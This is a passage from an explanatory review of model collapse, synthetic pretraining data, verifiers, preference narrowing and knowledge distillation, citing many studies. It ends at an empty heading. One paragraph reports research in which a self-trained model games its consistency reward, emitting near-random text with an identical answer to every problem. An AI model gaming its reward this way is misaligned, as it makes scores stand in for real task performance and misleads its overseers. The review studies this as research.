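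Dohmatob and colleagues argue that giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem unless their total weight shrinks towards zero. It does lower the floor, though. When p is small, halving the weight of synthetic examples has about the same effect as halving p, so the floor drops to about a quarter of its previous level.

They also predicted that larger models suffer more when the synthetic data differ noticeably from the real data, because they fit the discrepancy more closely. Once a model has more parameters than training examples, larger models can suffer less, but the error floor remains. They tested these predictions on small image classifiers and GPT-2 models they trained on simple stories.

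The theorem defines synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, so it applies equally to examples that people mislabel in a consistent way. A consistent bias creates the floor, whether it comes from a person or a model.

This is compatible with the result on accumulating data, in which the error also has a floor. It never drops below E₁, however many batches a researcher adds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues generate their synthetic labels with a model trained on the real data, so the mismatch is small if they start with plenty of real data, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues allow a mismatch of any size.

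The floor also depends on the order in which the model sees real and synthetic examples. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, studied stochastic gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks through many small adjustments. They found the same floor of about p²δ² when real and synthetic examples arrive in random order. When all the synthetic examples come before the real ones, the floor vanishes, even with the same value of p. The synthetic data then only determine where the second stage of training starts, and enough real data will correct a poor start.

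Synthetic data can even help in this two-stage version. Li and Zou prove that training on synthetic data first helps exactly when the resulting model, after the same training on real data, has less error than a model trained from the original starting point. But a developer can put the real data last only if someone has kept track of which data are real.

### When the synthetic data leave things out

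Synthetic data can also be correct but lack rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution. Earlier in 2024, in *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues studied how missing tails affect scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's error falls as developers add data.

Their simplest learner memorises the answer to every question in its training data and fails on all others. Like words, some questions are more common than others, and the ith most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i^β. After T real examples, the learner's error is roughly T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β. With β = 1.5, for example, c is one third, so a thousand times as much data cuts the error to a tenth.

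Now suppose that the examples come from a generator that never produces anything rarer than the kth question. The error becomes roughly

T^(−c) + k^(−(β − 1))

Ignoring constant factors, the second term is 0.01 when β = 1.5 and k = 10,000. The first term falls to the same level after a million examples. Generating more after that has little effect, because the learner has already seen everything the generator can produce.

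Developers cause such a cutoff deliberately when they use top-k or nucleus sampling. It also occurs unintentionally, because a generator trained on T₀ examples will have missed most questions beyond about rank T₀^(1/β). The second term is then about T₀^(−c), so the learner can't do much better than if it had trained on the generator's own training data. If the process repeats for n generations with the same amount of data each time, this term grows to about n × T₀^(−c).

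Adding real data eventually ends the plateau. If a share π of the examples is real, the error starts falling again after about k^β/π examples. In the example above, with 1% real data, this takes about 100 million examples, a million of them real. From then on, the error falls as though the learner had trained on the real data alone.

This seems to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, in which a fixed share of synthetic data leaves a permanent floor on the model's error, but the two papers assume different flaws in the synthetic data. In *A Tale of Tails*, the synthetic data contain the right answers to common questions and omit rare ones, so a single real example is enough to teach a rare answer. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic answers conflict with the real answers to the same questions, and the model averages the two. Generated text presumably both omits rare answers and conflicts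 with real data.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on Llama2-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned first on Wikipedia articles and then on text from earlier generations of the model. They also trained small networks to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Large divisors are rare because the chance that the answer is k is proportional to 1/k². Networks trained on another network's answers stopped improving and did not learn some of the divisors that networks trained on correct answers learned. When the researchers mixed in correct answers, the networks started improving again after a delay. They expect a less abrupt change in tasks with several possible answers, as in ordinary text.

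### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. They also forecast which kinds of collapse will affect future models pretrained on web data.

| What counts as collapse | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The test loss rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| The test loss rises at all | None |
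| The test loss grows without limit over the generations | Will not happen |
| The variance of the output shrinks towards zero | None specifically, though they call loss of diversity a real issue |
| The usual relation between data and test loss changes | May happen |
| Distinct groups in the data disappear or merge | Some loss, extent unclear |
| Rare cases disappear | Some loss, extent unclear |
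| Models produce things that have no counterpart in the real data | None |

The first three definitions concern test loss, the fifth concerns the value of additional data, and the rest concern the shape of the distribution.

Much of the dispute over accumulating data comes from different definitions of collapse. In the regression example, accumulating data makes the error rise by up to 64% and then level off. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so by their definition the model has not collapsed. It has collapsed for someone who counts any rise in error, or who expects more data to bring the usual improvement. Papers often don't specify how large a rise must be to count as catastrophic.

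Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on real images and a growing number of synthetic ones. The distance between its images and the real ones doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

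Agreeing on a definition would still leave questions open, because most of the reassuring results concern average test loss. Schaeffer and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody has worked out how accumulating data affects the other kinds of collapse. Rare cases contribute little to an average, so a model could lose many of them while its test loss barely changes. As a small example, the autoencoder stopped drawing glasses even though its data accumulated.

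### Which conditions are realistic

To decide which results matter for future models, Schaeffer and colleagues give more weight to studies whose conditions resemble current pretraining. They list five trends:

- Developers use more and more computing power.
- Training sets are growing. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third.
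- The quality of training data is improving, because filters are getting better and so are the models that write synthetic text.
- Synthetic data accumulate alongside real data.
- The real share of the total is falling.

On this basis, Schaeffer and colleagues discount the replace experiments, since developers don't delete earlier data after training a model. They also discount some reassuring results. For example, Bertrand and colleagues proved that models can remain stable if each starts from its predecessor's parameters, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of no leading model whose developers trained it that way. Zhu and colleagues proposed editing the training text instead of generating it afresh. Their proof requires the number of edits to fall by at least a fixed proportion each generation, but in their experiment it fell only slightly.

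The criteria are open to objections, several of which Schaeffer and colleagues raise themselves. The five trends might be inaccurate, badly weighted or likely to change. They might also neglect other kinds of training, such as fine-tuning, which often uses small collections of mostly synthetic data. And it might be wiser to err on the side of caution, because nobody can easily clean up a web filled with poor generated text.

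Some of the trends look less secure than others. Training sets can't keep growing at the same pace if developers run out of new text, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the supply is limited. Better average quality doesn't guarantee that rare material survives filtering, since a preference for polished prose may remove dialects and obscure facts. Maintaining quality also takes work. *Escaping Collapse* (Babakniya, 2025) points out that without proper curation, synthetic data can make a language model's performance level off or even collapse after many rounds of training, and offers a theory of how much curation is enough.

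The assumption that data accumulate is sound for the web as a whole, but developers train on only a selection of it. Accumulate-then-subsample, which has weaker guarantees, is probably the closer description for many models. The lead author and others behind the criteria also took part in both of the main studies of accumulating data, which do well by those criteria. Weighting the evidence is a matter of judgement, and researchers from the other camp might have done it differently, though the overlap doesn't make the criteria wrong.

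### How much real data is enough

The accumulate experiments add no real data after the first generation, but people keep writing new text. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a data pool that gains a batch of real and synthetic examples each generation. The next model learns from the whole pool without knowing which examples are real. The data follow a Gaussian, and they ask whether the estimated curve converges to the true one.

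For each generation, Turgeman and Tirer multiply the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of the whole pool. They prove that the estimate converges to the truth exactly when the sum of these products grows without limit. If the batches are all the same size, the tth batch makes up about 1/t of the pool, so the sum is roughly

r₁/1 + r₂/2 + r₃/3 + …

where rₜ is the real share of the tth batch. With any constant share, even 1%, the sum grows without limit and the estimate converges. The share can even fall to zero, provided it does so slowly. If it falls as 1/ln t, it is still 14% after a thousand generations and 7% after a million, and the estimate converges. If it falls as 1/√t, it is 3% after a thousand generations and 0.1% after a million, and a permanent error remains. That error is limited, however. Even if no real data arrive after the first batch, the expected squared error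 of the mean never exceeds twice its initial value.

In *Strong Model Collapse*, by contrast, even a pool that is 90% real leaves a permanent floor on error. The two theorems make different assumptions about the generator. Turgeman and Tirer refit the generator every generation, so the synthetic data improve as the estimate does. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed mismatch between synthetic and real data. The web probably contains both kinds of synthetic data. Newer models correct some of the faults of older ones, but a fault that every generation shares, such as a preference for likely wordings, would act like a fixed mismatch.

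Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. As long as more than half of each batch is real, doubling the data halves the squared error, as it would with real data alone. Below half, the error falls much more slowly. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 10% is real, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 1% is real. In one calculation, a pool of a million examples, about 100,000 of them real, gave an estimate of the mean only about as accurate as one from 100 real examples. Discarding the synthetic examples, if they could be identified, would have made the estimate as accurate as one from about 100,000 real examples.

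Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When each new batch of training data included some real images, the later models were better than the first, and they improved faster when the share of real images was larger. With no new real images, the models never improved, but their error remained limited. The one result that contradicted the theory was that models trained on a large share of synthetic images stopped improving after a while. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method may be the cause.

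*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines a different task, identifying which of many variables affect an outcome. Keeping a share α of real data multiplies the random fluctuation from the generator by (1 − α)², so 10% real data removes 19% of the fluctuation and 50% removes 75%. Mixing outcomes from the real process and the model also makes the data less uniform, which offsets part of the gain.

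Other researchers have looked for a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) consider a model that chooses among n possible outcomes and trains on a growing pool of data. Earlier work had measured the model's error as the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities, which is misleading when there are many outcomes. For example, if two distributions are each spread evenly over a different half of a million outcomes, they have no outcomes in common, yet the distance between them is only 0.002.

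With a measure that doesn't shrink in this way, Marchi and colleagues find that the ratio needed for their guarantee rises much more steeply with the number of outcomes, n. To keep the error near 1/n, the ratio should grow slightly faster than n^2.5 under this measure, rather than in proportion to n as under the old one.

Developers can't use these numbers to determine how much human data a model needs, because the theorem gives a sufficient condition, and a lower ratio might also work. For 100 equally likely outcomes, with perfect training and plain sampling, the theorem requires more than 20,000 human examples for every synthetic one. Yet in that case the equation that Marchi and colleagues use to describe training converges to the human distribution for any ratio of human to synthetic data above zero.

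### Models that learn from each other

All these results concern a single line of models, each learning from its predecessors. On the web, models from many developers learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. In each round, every model trains anew on its sources' latest output. A model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

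Wu and colleagues show that the arrows determine which models collapse. A source is stable if it supplies real data or if its developers no longer update it. A model collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, and so does every model that learns from it, directly or through others. No other models collapse. This rule holds for linear regression and, in the limit of large samples, for a broad class of other statistical methods.

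Real data do not always protect a model under this rule. Suppose models A, B and C train only on one another, while D trains on real data and on C's output. A, B and C have no stable source, so they drift away from the truth. D also collapses, even if nearly all its data are real, because it inherits a fixed fraction of C's error, which grows without limit.

It may take a very long time, though. If C's squared error grows by E₁ per generation, as it does under replace, and C supplies 1% of D's data, then D picks up about one ten-thousandth of that error, so adding E₁ to D's error would take around 10,000 generations. If C supplied half of D's data, it would take about four.

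The outcome for a whole network can change when one model starts learning from another. In another example, four models learn from a fifth that its developers have stopped updating, and one of the four also receives real data. None of them collapses. If the developers start training the fifth model on the output of one of the others, those two models form a closed loop with no stable source. All five then collapse, including the one that still receives real data.

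The rule also means that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing. For example, a student distilled from a teacher that no longer changes will copy some of the teacher's mistakes, but they won't grow from round to round. A developer who trains on unlabelled web pages can't check whether the rule is satisfied.

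## What happens when developers train on generated text on purpose

Developers who train on generated text on purpose control both what goes into the generator and how much of its output they keep. In the experiments that end in collapse, researchers train each model on its predecessor's unfiltered output. Developers who get better models from synthetic data usually add information, either by giving the generator a human-written document to work from or by checking its output against something outside the generator.

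### Rephrasing a document and writing a new one

When a developer asks a model to rewrite a web page, the facts come from the page and the model supplies the wording. When the developer asks for a new text on some topic, the facts have to come from the model too. The new text leaves out whatever the model never learned and repeats whatever it got wrong.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. The researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite pages from an unfiltered web crawl as either encyclopedia-style prose or questions and answers. They also used it to write textbooks. The model drafted a ten-chapter outline from a web page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, so the page supplied little more than the topic.

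Their samples show that rephrasing keeps most but not all of the content. One source is a shop page for a Porsche intercooler, which cools the air going into the engine. The encyclopedia-style version keeps the figures, including the seller's claim that the part has 35% more cooling area than any rival. The question-and-answer version gives the cooling area of the original part as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", which compares that part with itself. A textbook outline about a baseball team's spring training lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's two main training fields.

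### Mixing generated text with web text

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They measured test loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text, such as books, research papers and court opinions.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Reaches the same test loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
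| Textbooks only | Notably higher test loss |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Higher test loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Lower test loss after about 20 billion tokens |

A finer search found that the best proportion of rephrased text was about 30%. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small models with little data, and it rose with scale.

Using a larger model to rephrase the text helped only up to a point. Text from a model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from tidying up the web pages, which a mid-sized model can do well enough, rather than from the generator's own knowledge.

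Tidying up text reduces its variety. The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the crawl, and words that were common in the test text but rare in training raised the loss. But the crawl didn't give the best results, even though it had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to those of the test text. Kang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between quality and diversity is more complicated than word counts can show.

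They describe their evidence on model collapse as mixed. They saw no degradation from rephrased text, but the textbook results resembled what the theory of collapse predicts. They also fitted curves to estimate the loss with unlimited data and model size, and nearly every training set that included synthetic text had a lower estimated loss than web text alone. This is compatible with Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem, in which even 1% synthetic data creates a permanent error floor, because the theorem compares synthetic data with real data that match the test. An unfiltered web crawl doesn't match a test made up largely of books, papers and court opinions, so both sources have an error floor, and a mixture can have a lower one than either.

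The 5- to 10-fold speed-up is relative to training on unfiltered web text. Most developers filter their crawls, so their speed-up would probably be smaller. The experiments also cover only one round of training on generated text, and they measure loss, which is a poor measure of whether the models learned false facts from passages like the one about the intercooler.

### Training on synthetic text alone

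In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at several universities and the French AI company PleIAs trained models entirely on synthetic text. They started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and generated almost 80 billion tokens, about a fifth of them in languages other than English.

They first fine-tuned two helper models on examples from a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available. One helper wrote questions about a passage from an article. The other received the question, the passage and a related passage, and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The researchers repeated this 100 times for every passage.

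When the developers prompted one large model with varying instructions, the questions it generated were very similar. So they chose each question's requirements at random, including its difficulty, its language and the kind of person asking. About a fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

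To separate the effect of the data from that of the model's design, the researchers trained three identical 600-million-parameter models with the same amount of computing, one on the synthetic text, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. The last two could not produce valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the researchers briefly trained them further on conversations and exam questions. The synthetic-data model still scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. However, its training had included question answering throughout, and a longer extra stage for the other two might have narrowed the gap.

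The models' knowledge stayed close to the original articles. The researchers asked their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, about 500 subjects from those articles. It declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of its checkable claims agreed with Wikipedia. On 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its checkable claims agreed. A comparable model trained on web text declined 7% of the time on these 600 subjects, and 81% of its claims agreed. Generating 100 questions about a passage gives a model more ways to learn the facts in it but doesn't add new facts.

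The paper says that basing the text on real articles and varying the tasks reduces the risk of model collapse "by construction". Its experiments cover a single generation, though, so they don't show what would happen if someone trained a second model on the first one's output. The recipe also relies on people for its facts and on a frontier model for its examples of reasoning.

### Generate, check, keep, retrain

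Developers can also add information after generation with a verifier, a check that draws on something outside the generator. They generate many answers, check each one and train the next model on those that pass.

Suppose a model answers "47 × 86" ten times. It gives 4,032 five times, the correct answer of 4,042 three times, and 4,142 twice. Training on all ten answers teaches the next model to give 4,032 about half the time. If the developer checks the answers with a calculator and keeps only the three correct ones, the next model learns to give 4,042. The first model produced the right answer, but the developer needed the calculator to identify it.

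Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how often a model can produce a correct answer without being able to identify it. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of five-by-five grids of numbers, a standard problem in linear algebra. When the model gave a single answer, it was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of the grids. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the grids. But the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model could not reliably pick out its own good answers.

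The researchers then trained new models on the first model's answers. When the answers weren't checked, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original number, produced a model worse than the first. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled.

Real verifiers make mistakes, so Feng and colleagues worked out how many a developer can afford. In their simplest case, every question has two possible answers. The generator is wrong with probability p, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The kept answers then consist of (1 − p)φ right ones and pψ wrong ones. These are equal when p reaches the breakdown point

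p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below this point and gets everything wrong if p is above it. For example, suppose the generator gives 1,000 answers and 600 of them are wrong, so that p = 0.6:

| Verifier | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | p* | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | 0.50 | Learns the wrong answers |
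| Keeps 90% of right and 30% of wrong answers | 360 | 180 | 0.75 | Learns the right answers |
| Keeps 90% of right and 80% of wrong answers | 360 | 480 | 0.53 | Learns the wrong answers |

The change is more gradual in practice. In the eigenvalue task, new models began to outperform the generator when p* was about 0.65. A verifier that kept every right answer could therefore accept roughly 54% of the wrong ones and still help. Most of the training examples would still be wrong at that point. The right answers presumably don't need a majority to have an effect, because there are many ways to get an eigenvalue wrong.

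A better model isn't always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise news articles and tried several ways of selecting its best summaries for retraining. The newer Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama 2's own confidence worked better, possibly because the summaries it ranked highly were easy to learn from. Comparing the generated summaries with human-written ones worked best. A model trained on the top eighth selected this way outperformed one trained on the entire human-written set.

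### When the verifier is wrong

Feng and colleagues tested a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a developer repeats the cycle with the same imperfect verifier. In the paper's theory, a model estimates some unknown quantities, and the verifier accepts only data close to its own estimate of them. Each round moves the model closer to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

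Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11 and the model starts at 13. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 12, then 11.5, then 11.25. Its error falls from 3 towards 1, but never below 1. If the model had started at 10.5, the same verifier would have moved it towards 11 and increased its error from 0.5 towards 1.

They saw similar behaviour in an image generator that started with only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated digits that the verifier scored as most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures, the generator improved until it was almost as good as one trained directly on all 60,000. Verifiers trained on fewer pictures led to smaller gains, and the weakest ones made the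 generator worse. Without a verifier, the generator deteriorated badly.

The generator had therefore learned indirectly from pictures that were not in its training data, but it also picked up the verifier's faults. The verifier rejected too many of the digits that were hard to generate, which limited variety. Yi and colleagues had to select the best 10% of each digit separately so that the easy digits would not dominate the training set.

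How much verifier error a model can tolerate also depends on what it already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They deliberately corrupted some of the training questions' answer keys. Llama models learning mathematics and Qwen models learning graph puzzles got worse once at least half of the answer keys were wrong. Qwen models learning mathematics were less affected, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the large amount of mathematics in the models' pretraining.

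### When a model checks its own answers

Outside checks are expensive or unavailable for many questions, so some developers ask the model to judge its own work. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had small Qwen3 models write eight solutions to each question, then check whether each solution fit the question, had sound facts and logic, and reached the correct answer. They repeated each check five times and kept only solutions that passed every time.

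This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on two mathematics competitions by 8.4 percentage points. Simply asking the model whether each solution was correct raised it by 4.9 points. In programming, the model improved when trained on the selected solutions but became worse than before training when trained on all of them unchecked.

Training a model on answers it has checked itself can work without outside information because recognising a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. The model becomes more likely to give the good answers it could already produce occasionally. It does not learn new facts, and it keeps any mistake it fails to detect.

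Lee and Liang trained for one round, but over a longer period a model can learn to satisfy its own check without getting better at the task. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. Its average score on three other sets of problems roughly doubled at first. But on the hardest training set, its accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps. It eventually produced nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned the highest possible reward because its answers always agreed.

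In the multiplication example, this method would have rewarded 4,032. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, even if that answer is wrong. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is not yet settled when self-generated rewards can safely replace a real check.

Another option is to change how models learn from generated text. In *FORTIFAI* (2025), Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues noticed that models assign unusually high probabilities to text they generated themselves. They had the training program ignore any token whose probability was already above a threshold such as 90%, which gives more weight to words the model is less sure of, often rarer ones. Their models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they deteriorated. The method can help preserve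 variety, but it doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

### How preferences narrow what a model writes

Many tasks have no correct answer, so developers select for what people like. They collect ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more common. This can make the model's answers less varied even if nobody trains another model on them.

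Suppose a model describes sunsets in a plain style half the time and a florid style the other half, and raters always find the florid version slightly better. If a developer generates four descriptions at a time and keeps the raters' favourite, the developer keeps a plain one only when all four are plain, which happens about 6% of the time. After one round of selection, about 94% of the kept descriptions are florid, even though the raters' preference was slight.

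Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The model that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If florid and plain descriptions start out equally likely and florid ones earn one point more, the florid share rises to 73% when β = 1 and to 98% when β = 0.25.

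A larger sample slows the chance losses in model collapse, but a preference always pushes in the same direction, however large the sample, and can make something rare much more common. The developer may even want the narrowing, for example if the answers that disappear are insults.

The two processes can combine when developers retrain on the selected output. After a second round of choosing the best of four, only about 15 sunset descriptions in a million would still be plain. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work by Ferbach and colleagues in which a model that repeatedly learns from the outputs people prefer ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward.

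### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a preference that spread through several models. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often in its answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The models used these creatures in metaphors. The increase was even more noticeable with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

Responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy" made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI's staff traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. They compared answers to the same problems with and without the two creature words, and in 76.2% of the data sets the reward tended to be higher for answers with the words.

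OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy setting was on, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without it. The company also reused model-generated answers as fine-tuning data, and later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. Staff also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

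OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet goblins appeared in its output more often than in GPT-5.4's. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to discourage mentions of them.

The goblin habit is better described as a rewarded quirk that the reuse of data may have reinforced than as "model collapse." The goblins spread partly because OpenAI trained models on earlier models' output, as in a collapse experiment. But the habit began with a reward rather than a sampling error, and it made a rare word common instead of making it disappear. OpenAI does not report any loss of accuracy or of other rare content. How much the reuse contributed is unclear, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model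 trained on the same rewards but without the recycled answers.

Researchers who study self-training also use "model collapse" loosely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* uses it for a model that becomes certain of its most likely answer, and Shafayat and colleagues use it for the model that gave one answer to everything. The rewards caused both failures, and more human-written text in pretraining would not necessarily have prevented them.

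### Evidence from released models

Companies train their released models on generated text. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it fine-tunes models on answers "written by humans or existing models" before applying reinforcement learning (quoted in Willison, 2025). Microsoft trained its early Phi models largely on synthetic textbooks. According to *It's All Training*, later versions brought back selected web text. Kang and colleagues report that the developers of Phi-4 acknowledged that synthetic data may have limited factual grounding and may increase the risk of made-up facts.

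Much less is public about generated text that enters pretraining by accident. Kang and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that evidence from large-scale, practical pretraining was limited and that catastrophic failures were not yet widespread. Their largest models were far smaller than frontier models. To measure the effect directly, a developer would have to find the generated pages reliably and pretrain a frontier model twice, with and without them. None of the experiments described here does this.

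Newer models have continued to improve on standard tests while generated text has spread across the web, so a severe collapse has probably not happened yet. But those tests could easily miss a gradual loss of rare knowledge. They also did not reveal the goblins, which OpenAI began to investigate after users complained about the model's manner and a safety researcher noticed the goblins. Users are much less likely to notice that a model has stopped mentioning an obscure village or an uncommon surname than that it keeps repeating an odd word.

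## How distillation passes a capability from one model to another

In distillation, as in the collapse experiments, a model learns from another model's output. But the developer usually does this once and picks a teacher better than the student, so the student can improve a lot even if no person wrote the answers it learns from.

### From ensembles to soft targets

Engineers can often get better predictions by training several models and averaging their outputs. Such a group, called an ensemble, takes several times as much computation to run as a single model. In 2006, Bucila and colleagues showed that one smaller model could learn to reproduce what a large ensemble had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean generalised the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis from the same year, attributes the term "knowledge distillation" to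 their paper.

Suppose a teacher sorts pictures into cars, trucks and carrots. It computes a score for each answer, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores v₁, v₂ and v₃ into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(vᵢ/T) / (e^(v₁/T) + e^(v₂/T) + e^(v₃/T))

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, as in this example for a picture of a car:

| Answer | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
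|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Truck | 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

An ordinary label for a picture of a car gives only the answer "car". The teacher's probabilities, or soft targets, also show that the picture looks more like a truck than a carrot. Another car might get a much lower score for "truck", and from many such differences the student learns which cars resemble trucks.

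Some of this information is in very small probabilities. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that a model gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another 2, it may be the other way round. At a temperature of 1, such probabilities have almost no effect on training. At a temperature of 20, they rise to about 50% and 35% of the probability for 2.

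Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the teacher on an example and compute its probabilities p at temperature T.
2. Run the student on the same example and compute its probabilities q at the same temperature.
3. Adjust the student's parameters to lower the loss.

If the correct answer is known, the loss usually has two parts:

loss = λT² × (−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ) + (1 − λ) × (−ln q_correct)

The first part of the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the ordinary loss on the correct answer, computed at a temperature of 1. The weight λ sets the balance between the two, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on the soft targets. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

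The factor T² keeps the first part from shrinking as the temperature rises. The push on the student's ith score is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, and a higher temperature also brings p and q closer together, so the push shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T². If the student starts with equal scores for all three answers, the push on "car" is 0.53 at T = 1 but only 0.04 at T = 4. Multiplying by T², which is 16, raises it to 0.69.

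At very high temperatures, this is equivalent to matching the teacher's scores directly, which is how Bucila's group had done it.

### A student that never saw a 3

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on ordinary labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained on the large one's soft targets, it made 74. Some of that gain may have come from soft targets reducing how much the network memorised its training data, because the version trained only on labels had no safeguard against this.

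The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of its errors came from a general bias against answering "3", and after they corrected this with a single adjustment, it recognised 98.6% of the threes. The teacher had been trained on threes, and the small probabilities it gave to "3" on pictures of other digits taught the student much of what a 3 looks like.

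The method also worked on a larger speech-recognition system, an older version of the one in Android's voice search. An ensemble of ten models raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single distilled model reached 60.8%.

### What the student learns from

Developers can't always get a language model's probabilities, so they also use other kinds of training signal.

| Variant | What the student learns from | What the developer needs from the teacher |
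|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | Probabilities for all possible next tokens | The full list of probabilities, which usually requires a copy of the model |
| Sampled text | Answers the teacher wrote | Text only |
| Written reasoning | Answers with the teacher's working | Text only, if it includes the working |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's grades for the student's own attempts | At least the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote |

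Sampled text contains less information per token than soft targets because it shows only the token the teacher produced at each position, not the probabilities of the alternatives. With enough samples, the token frequencies approach those probabilities, so a student with unlimited text would learn the same thing from either. Anyone who can question a chatbot can collect such text, even without its owner's permission.

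Written reasoning is also sampled text, but it is much longer than an answer alone. A student trained only on the answer to a multiplication problem, such as "4,042", has just a few tokens to imitate. If the teacher also writes out each partial product, the student can learn the procedure too.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

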